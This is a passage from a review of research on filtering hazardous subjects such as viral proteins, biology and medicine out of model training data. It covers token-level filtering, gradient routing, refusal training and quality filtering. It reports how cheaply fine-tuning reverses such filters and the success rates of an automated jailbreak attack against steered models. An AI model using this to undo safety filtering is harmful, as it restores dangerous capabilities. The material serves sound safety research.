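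Maiwald and colleagues reversed the removal by fine-tuning the models on the viral proteins they had left out. Average performance on the fill-in and mutation tasks returned to the unfiltered models' level at every size. The most expensive case, filling in hidden letters with the 3-billion-parameter model, took $47 to $79 of computing, and smaller models cost much less. Larger models improved more with each step of fine-tuning, but they also had more performance to recover.

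Even fine-tuning on permitted data, in this case measurements from non-viral proteins, closed 63 per cent of the gap between the largest filtered model's original score on viral mutations and the unfiltered model's. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so a difference between them remained. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, however, training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not help the filtered models. The results probably differ because mutations affect viral and non-viral proteins in some of the same ways, whereas Wikipedia articles contain few of the facts that WMDP-Bio tests.

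Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost, so some of the differences between model sizes could be due to chance. They also trained their models for less than a third as many steps as the original ESM-2 models. The effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped, so their figures may understate it for a fully trained model.

### Why the text models seemed more durable

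The costs of the two fine-tuning experiments were actually similar. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' longest runs would cost about $50. The amount of computing can also be compared directly, since training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For the text model, that gives

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

and the largest protein model needed between 1.4 and 2.4 × 10¹⁹ to recover fully. Maiwald and colleagues describe the $50 run as enough to reverse the text filter, but the filtered text models were still behind the unfiltered one at the end of it. Reversing the filter completely in this way would cost more. Even ten times as much would be only $500, so computing would not be the main obstacle in either case.

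Counting training in steps makes the text models look more durable than they were, because each step of the protein fine-tuning covered eight times as many tokens. The largest protein model was trained on between 0.8 and 1.3 billion tokens before it caught up on the fill-in task, while O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 305 million. At 305 million tokens, the protein model would also have been behind on this task, though it would have nearly recovered on mutations. Running the text experiment for four times as long would show how much of the difference comes from the amount of training.

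The kind of knowledge probably matters as well. Filling in a protein depends on patterns that recur across a whole family, so each new sequence improves the model's predictions for many others. Much of WMDP-Bio consists of separate facts, and a paper about one of them teaches the model little about the rest. This difference would explain why fine-tuning restored one ability faster than the other, even though a filter had removed both.

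The fine-tuning data also matched the missing data more closely in the protein study, where the team used the sequences that the filter had removed and tested the models on similar ones. O'Brien and colleagues removed about 35 million web documents with a keyword list but fine-tuned on fewer than 25,000 papers. The papers were the most relevant material available. Most of the web documents were probably irrelevant, but the rest may have included many simpler explanations of the same facts. A model trained only on specialist papers may learn more slowly than one that has also been trained on introductions to the subject.

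Outside the laboratory, the biggest difference may be access to data. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding data out of their estimate because most of the relevant protein sequences are public, but they acknowledge that this may not be true of other kinds of data. They concluded that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them. Their finding that a model needs data on a particular family suggests that restricting data could work, since it would keep that data out of the original model and away from anyone who later tried to retrain it.

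### What developers disclose

Many developers filter their training data for dangerous subjects, but few describe how. O'Brien and colleagues cite documents from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic that mention filtering for harmful content. None gives precise details of what or how much the company removed, what method it used, or how it checked the result.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, mentions filtering out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that OpenAI had hinted at filtering for GPT-4o as well. She said the large companies "are incredibly secretive, and don't really tell you anything," which she attributed to competition and worries about copyright claims.

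There are partial exceptions. Anthropic published the experiment by Chen and colleagues, including scores and a comparison of classifiers, but the experiment used research models of undisclosed size. Moonshot published hacking scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without the removal, so outsiders can see the effect on a model that people use. Developers of biological models tend to say what they left out. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and that the data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. The ESM3 developers also measured the effect and found that predictions about viral proteins became much worse, while predictions about other proteins hardly changed.

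This secrecy matters most when a company relies on filtering to make a release safe. According to UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary of the protein study from October, developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly. An outsider can test the released model, but without an unfiltered version to compare it with, a low score could mean that the filter worked or that the model would have been weak on the subject anyway. Publishing the scores of both versions and the share of documents removed would help without revealing the documents.

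Anthropic now sounds less enthusiastic about filtering. In 2026, looking back on its earlier work, it called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. A company that wants to offer biological knowledge to vetted scientists but not to the public would need a second model. It could make one by further training the filtered model on the text it had left out, and the protein study suggests that this could cost far less than starting again. Such easy reversal would help a company that keeps both versions on its own servers, although it is a weakness in a model that anyone can download.

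## Filtering single tokens, and what changes as models grow

When a page on another subject contains one sentence about the topic being filtered, a document filter must either discard the whole page or keep the sentence. Some of the French in GPT-2's training data was probably kept this way. To avoid this choice, Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens, which leaves the rest of each page for training.

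The models the researchers could afford to train were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in forget domain, the subject the models should not learn. Medicine included topics such as symptoms, treatments, drugs and human physiology, but not public health or psychology. The models should still learn biology, a neighbouring subject.

Rathi and Radford used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Only about 23 per cent of its documents had no medical tokens, and 37 per cent were more than a tenth medical. The other 40 per cent contained some medical tokens, but no more than a tenth. A document filter handles such pages badly because it must keep or remove each one whole. Rathi and Radford also built a document classifier for comparison, which flagged 18 per cent of the documents. About half the tokens in those documents were not medical, so removing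 the documents would discard a lot of harmless text.

### Labelling every token

Training a token classifier requires text in which every token has a label, and people rarely label text that finely. To produce the labels, Rathi and Radford used an existing sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B model. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. One Claude model described each feature, and another judged which descriptions were medical. After dropping unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600 medical features.

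A token counted as medical if at least two of these features had activations on it at least four standard deviations above their average. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one of the features. This should label all three words in "insert the catheter", whereas a keyword list might catch only "catheter".

Running Gemma over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford labelled 8.2 million tokens this way and trained a much smaller classifier on them. The classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing. On web pages it had an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built on a general-purpose model.

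They then used the labels in two ways. Loss masking lets the model read the flagged tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Suppose the classifier flags "amoxicillin" in "she took amoxicillin for a week". With loss masking, the model can still use the word to predict "for a week", and may learn something about the drug. Removal prevents this, but the model then has to learn from a sentence with a gap.

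### How far filtering set the models back

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. At each size, they trained one model on everything, one on the corpus without the flagged documents, and one with each kind of token filtering. They compared the models by compute slowdown:

slowdown = C ÷ C′

Here C is the compute used to train a filtered model, and C′ is the compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. If the filtered model took 10²⁰ operations to train and an unfiltered model matches it on medical text after 10¹⁸, the slowdown, C/C′, is 100.

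For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. These figures are easier to picture as model sizes. A model twice as large, trained on twice as much text, takes four times as much computing, so size grows with the square root of computing. The document-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with

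1.8 billion ÷ √30 ≈ 330 million parameters

and the same calculation gives about 22 million parameters for token removal. That is smaller than the smallest model in the main series, so the figure of 7,000 probably depends on extending a trend line beyond the sizes tested. The difference between the two methods is far too large for this to change the conclusion.

Testing models on how well they predict medical text also favours token filtering. Training never rewarded these models for producing medical words, so they may give such words a low probability partly for that reason, and not only because they lack medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford acknowledged this problem for loss masking and gave the 1.8-billion-parameter models other tests. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, the filtered models scored near chance. Token filtering slightly lowered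 scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on subjects further from medicine. However, the medical exams are hard for models of this size, and Rathi and Radford did not use them on smaller models because even the unfiltered ones scored too low to show a difference.

The effect of filtering is clearer in answers to everyday health questions. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model described contaminated food. The document-filtered model also mentioned food poisoning but blamed the wrong microbes. The model trained with loss masking answered, "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media can all contribute to the development of botulism." Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers and rated the token-filtered models' answers correct 10 to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model's. All the models followed ordinary instructions about equally well.

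Token removal was also the hardest to reverse. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. Reversing token removal took 13 times as much text as reversing RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of a subject. Reversing loss masking took 3 times as much text as reversing RMU, and reversing document filtering took 1.5 times as much.

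Filtering also works better when it starts early. In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting loss masking 40 per cent of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. A developer who filters only the last stage of training would therefore lose most of the benefit.

### Why the slowdown grows

The slowdown increased with model size for both documents and tokens because, as with the protein models, filtered models gained less from each increase in scale. A model's loss on a subject usually falls as a power of the computing used. Suppose it is A × C^(−α) without filtering and B × C^(−β) with it, where β is smaller than α. Finding the C′ at which the unfiltered model has the same loss gives

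slowdown = (B ÷ A)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

which keeps growing as C grows. If β were half of α, for instance, 100 times as much computing would make the slowdown 10 times larger.

As filtered models grow, they can fall further behind their unfiltered counterparts and still learn more. In the same example, C′ also grows tenfold, so the larger filtered model would match, on medicine, an unfiltered model trained with ten times as much computing as the one the smaller filtered model matched. This is consistent with Gu and colleagues' finding that larger models can learn rarer facts. A developer who wants to keep a model below some level of dangerous knowledge needs to know how much the model can do, which the slowdown doesn't measure.

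The trend may also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from a few that a search tool supplies. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters, a threshold slightly above the size of the models O'Brien and colleagues used.

### Whether a model must know a subject to refuse it

A developer who removes a subject from the training data usually also wants the model to decline questions about it. One objection to filtering is that a model can't reliably refuse what it can't recognise, so it may be better to teach it the subject and then teach it to refuse.

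Research on toxic text supports the objection. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score the documents in C4 for insults, threats and obscenity. They removed documents scoring above various thresholds and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on what remained. The more toxic text they removed, the less of it the models produced, but the worse the models were at identifying it, even after fine-tuning for that task. The models that identified it best were trained on a corpus without its least toxic documents.

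Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 the same, so that any harm would not come from having less clean text. Then they tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. These are toxicity scores out of 100 on one of their two tests:

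| Method applied after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan text made the model more toxic before steering but much easier to correct. Part of its advantage under strong steering came with a greater loss in its ability to predict ordinary web text than the clean model suffered. But medium steering harmed the 4chan model's predictions about as much as strong steering harmed the clean model's, and left it less than half as toxic as the clean model. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more examples of toxicity represents it more separately from other concepts, so steering away from it disturbs them less. When 4chan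 text made up more than 10 per cent of the training data, the benefit under steering shrank.

The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. With strong steering, an automated attack got harmful answers from the clean model on 46 per cent of 200 prompts and from the 4chan model on 38.5 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine. They fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions, possibly because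 its training data still contained scattered medical text from other pages, which may have left medicine neither familiar nor clearly unfamiliar to it.

They attribute the difference to vocabulary. A model without medical training can refuse medical questions by noticing unfamiliar words, but insults and threats consist largely of words that also appear in harmless text. To recognise toxic text, a model has to learn from examples how people use those words to hurt each other.

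In a further test that supports this explanation, Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The classifiers could distinguish medical from non-medical text almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, but in token-filtered models they were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A token-filtered model can learn to refuse medicine as a whole, but would probably struggle to answer a question about a safe dose while refusing one about a lethal dose. The objection therefore still applies when a developer wants a model to answer some medical questions and refuse others.

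### Filtering with imperfect labels

Even Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11 per cent of tokens. To test how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random and trained new models. The first few extra errors made filtering much less effective, and further errors made less difference.

A developer with a poor classifier can partly compensate by lowering its threshold so that it removes more text. Rathi and Radford tried this on models of up to 521 million parameters. The stricter filters worsened predictions of all kinds of text, but medical text most, and larger models recovered much of the harmless knowledge from the text that remained. This option suits a developer with computing power and text to spare.

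Token classifiers were only slightly less effective as filters when they were trained on coarser labels, with Claude labelling whole sentences or documents and every token inheriting the label. Rathi and Radford also trained larger classifiers on labels from a very small model. The larger token classifier became more accurate than its teacher, while the larger document classifier became less accurate. This matters for subjects in which nobody has a reliable labelling model. However, all these classifiers identify text about medicine, which may differ from the text that makes a model better at medicine. For example, a passage on statistics could help a model interpret a clinical trial even if it contains no medical words.

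### Confining a subject to removable parts

Another approach keeps the unwanted text in the corpus but controls which part of the network learns from it. The developer deletes that part after training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to do this by blocking some of the weight updates that training would normally make, so that labelled text changes only chosen parts of the network.

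The method can also capture related text that nobody labelled. Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single position in the model's internal vectors. After training, the words most closely associated with that position included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They call this effect absorption, and it occurs because once part of the network handles some of a subject, other text on the subject tends to use and adjust the same part. In a test on children's stories, aimed at removing stories about trees and forests, the method worked better than filtering when only some of those stories had labels.

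Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version. They set aside a small part of every layer, about 2 to 3 per cent of its units, for the forget domain. Training then depends on the label:

- For text labelled as the forget domain, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved part changes.
- For text labelled as safe, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest learns to work without it.
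- For everything else, training proceeds as usual.

At the end, they set the reserved weights to zero.

To test how the method copes with missed text, they trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled, as an imperfect classifier would, and compared the result with ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish. When 20 per cent of the Spanish had no label, or 144 million tokens, the 64-million-parameter model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The ratio of the two, which Shilov and colleagues call leakage, is

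965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

For a filter, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. With up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02. Leakage was lower in larger models, but the models ranged only from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

The second test was more realistic. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using an existing classifier's labels for whole articles. Their weak filter removed only the biology articles. Their strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science, which contain some biology. They measured a compute penalty, 1 − C′/C, so a penalty of 95 per cent is the same as a slowdown of 20. These are the penalties in per cent:

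| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| Removable part | 99 | 38 | 5 |

The negative figures mean that the filtered models learned general knowledge better than the unfiltered one. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones trained on other text in place of the biology.

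Deleting the reserved part removed the most biology, equivalent to a roughly 100-fold slowdown, and preserved more of the related sciences than the strict filter did. But the weak filter looks like a good tradeoff here, because it removed nearly as much biology with little harm to the related sciences, and general knowledge improved. Shilov and colleagues reply that larger models learn more from the text a filter misses, which would make the weak filter less effective at scale. The trend in the Spanish test suggests that their own method would lose less of its effectiveness, but nobody has tested this on a large model.

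All three approaches resisted further training to a similar degree. Relearning biology took 85 million tokens after the weak filter and 92 million after either the strict filter or the deletion, compared with 13 million after RMU.

Gradient routing could also give a developer two models from one training run, a full version and one without the reserved part. This failed in the setup that removed biology best, because the full model was also poor at biology, with a penalty of 85 per cent. A looser setup reduced the full model's penalty to 30 per cent, while deleting the reserved part still produced a penalty of 88 per cent. Neither model would match one trained for its purpose, but a developer would need only one training run. Shilov and colleagues expect that, as with filtering, a user could still supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.

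### When filtering for quality stops helping

Most filters target quality rather than subject, and developers have long assumed that removing bad text makes a better model. Longpre and colleagues found good support for this in 2023. When they removed the 9 per cent of C4 that a classifier rated lowest, scores on question answering rose by 2.5 per cent on average. Average scores were still slightly higher than with no filter when they removed 54 per cent, though scores on questions about books fell by 6.7 per cent.

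Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, reached a different conclusion by giving models far more computing for each page of text. They worked with Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which most corpora come. From it they drew random samples of between 670 million and 10 billion tokens, and trained models with between 15 million and 7 billion parameters on them, often many times over. On the smallest sample, they compared five filters:

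| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| Contains common English words | 50.4% |
| Little repetition | 45.3% |
| In English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb plus removal of duplicates and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

With little compute, models trained on the unfiltered sample were the worst at predicting three collections of cleaner text. But after enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions. Scores on easy question-answering tests showed roughly the same pattern. The smallest model seemed unlikely ever to do better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on four of the five filtered versions.

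The unfiltered sample gave the best results, even though the English filter would have removed nearly three-quarters of it and two of the three test collections were English web text. A large model apparently learned something useful about English from text in other languages, or from pages too messy for a classifier to recognise as English.

Mohri and colleagues then added worse text on purpose. Documents of random letters hurt small models but made less and less difference as models grew. Ordinary web pages with their words in random order helped. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with this scrambled text added than with the real text alone, even when there was up to four times as much scrambled text as real text. A model can still learn from a scrambled page that "Paris" and "France" tend to occur together. Mohri and colleagues expect false statements to do more harm,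 but among the pages they found relevant to exam questions in four subjects, far more supported the right answer than contradicted it.

The comparison depends on a shortage of text. DCLM-Baseline left only about 14 million tokens of the smallest sample, so the longest training runs repeated the same pages thousands of times. Increasing that to 100 million tokens did not change the result, but the unfiltered sample was still much larger. Longpre and colleagues' filters left plenty of text and were applied to corpora that already excluded much of the web's worst text. Both results make sense if quality filtering helps developers who will run out of computing power before text, and harms those in the opposite position.

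Developers are still far from the second situation. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but only after about ten passes through the 10-billion-token one. From such crossing points, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on an entire archive of 240 trillion tokens would take about 10³⁰ operations to beat RefinedWeb, 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs. If training made four passes through the archive, the model would need about 170 trillion parameters, roughly a hundred times as many as the largest open model that Li tested on obscure facts.

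### Why both results can be true

Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective with scale, while Mohri and colleagues found that it eventually becomes harmful. These findings are compatible because they concern different abilities. Rathi and Radford measured how well models did on the subject they removed, where they wanted poor performance. Mohri and colleagues measured general ability, to which nearly any text can contribute. The same filter could greatly reduce a model's knowledge of medicine and slightly reduce its knowledge of everything else.

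The second effect would matter more if text became scarce. Rathi and Radford's larger models could make up for discarded text by learning more from the rest, but a model already trained on the whole web many times has less left to learn. This favours filtering tokens over documents, since a document filter also discards the harmless text on the pages it flags.

Mohri and colleagues' results also make subject filtering look harder. If a large model can learn from pages whose words are in random order, then garbled or fragmentary text on a dangerous subject may teach it something too. A classifier trained on well-written papers could easily miss such text. A developer who gave up quality filtering would also have nearly eight times as much text to check, since RefinedWeb keeps 13 per cent of the sample. If the subject is equally common in the filtered and unfiltered text, and the subject filter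 has the same recall on both, nearly eight times as much text on that subject would get through.
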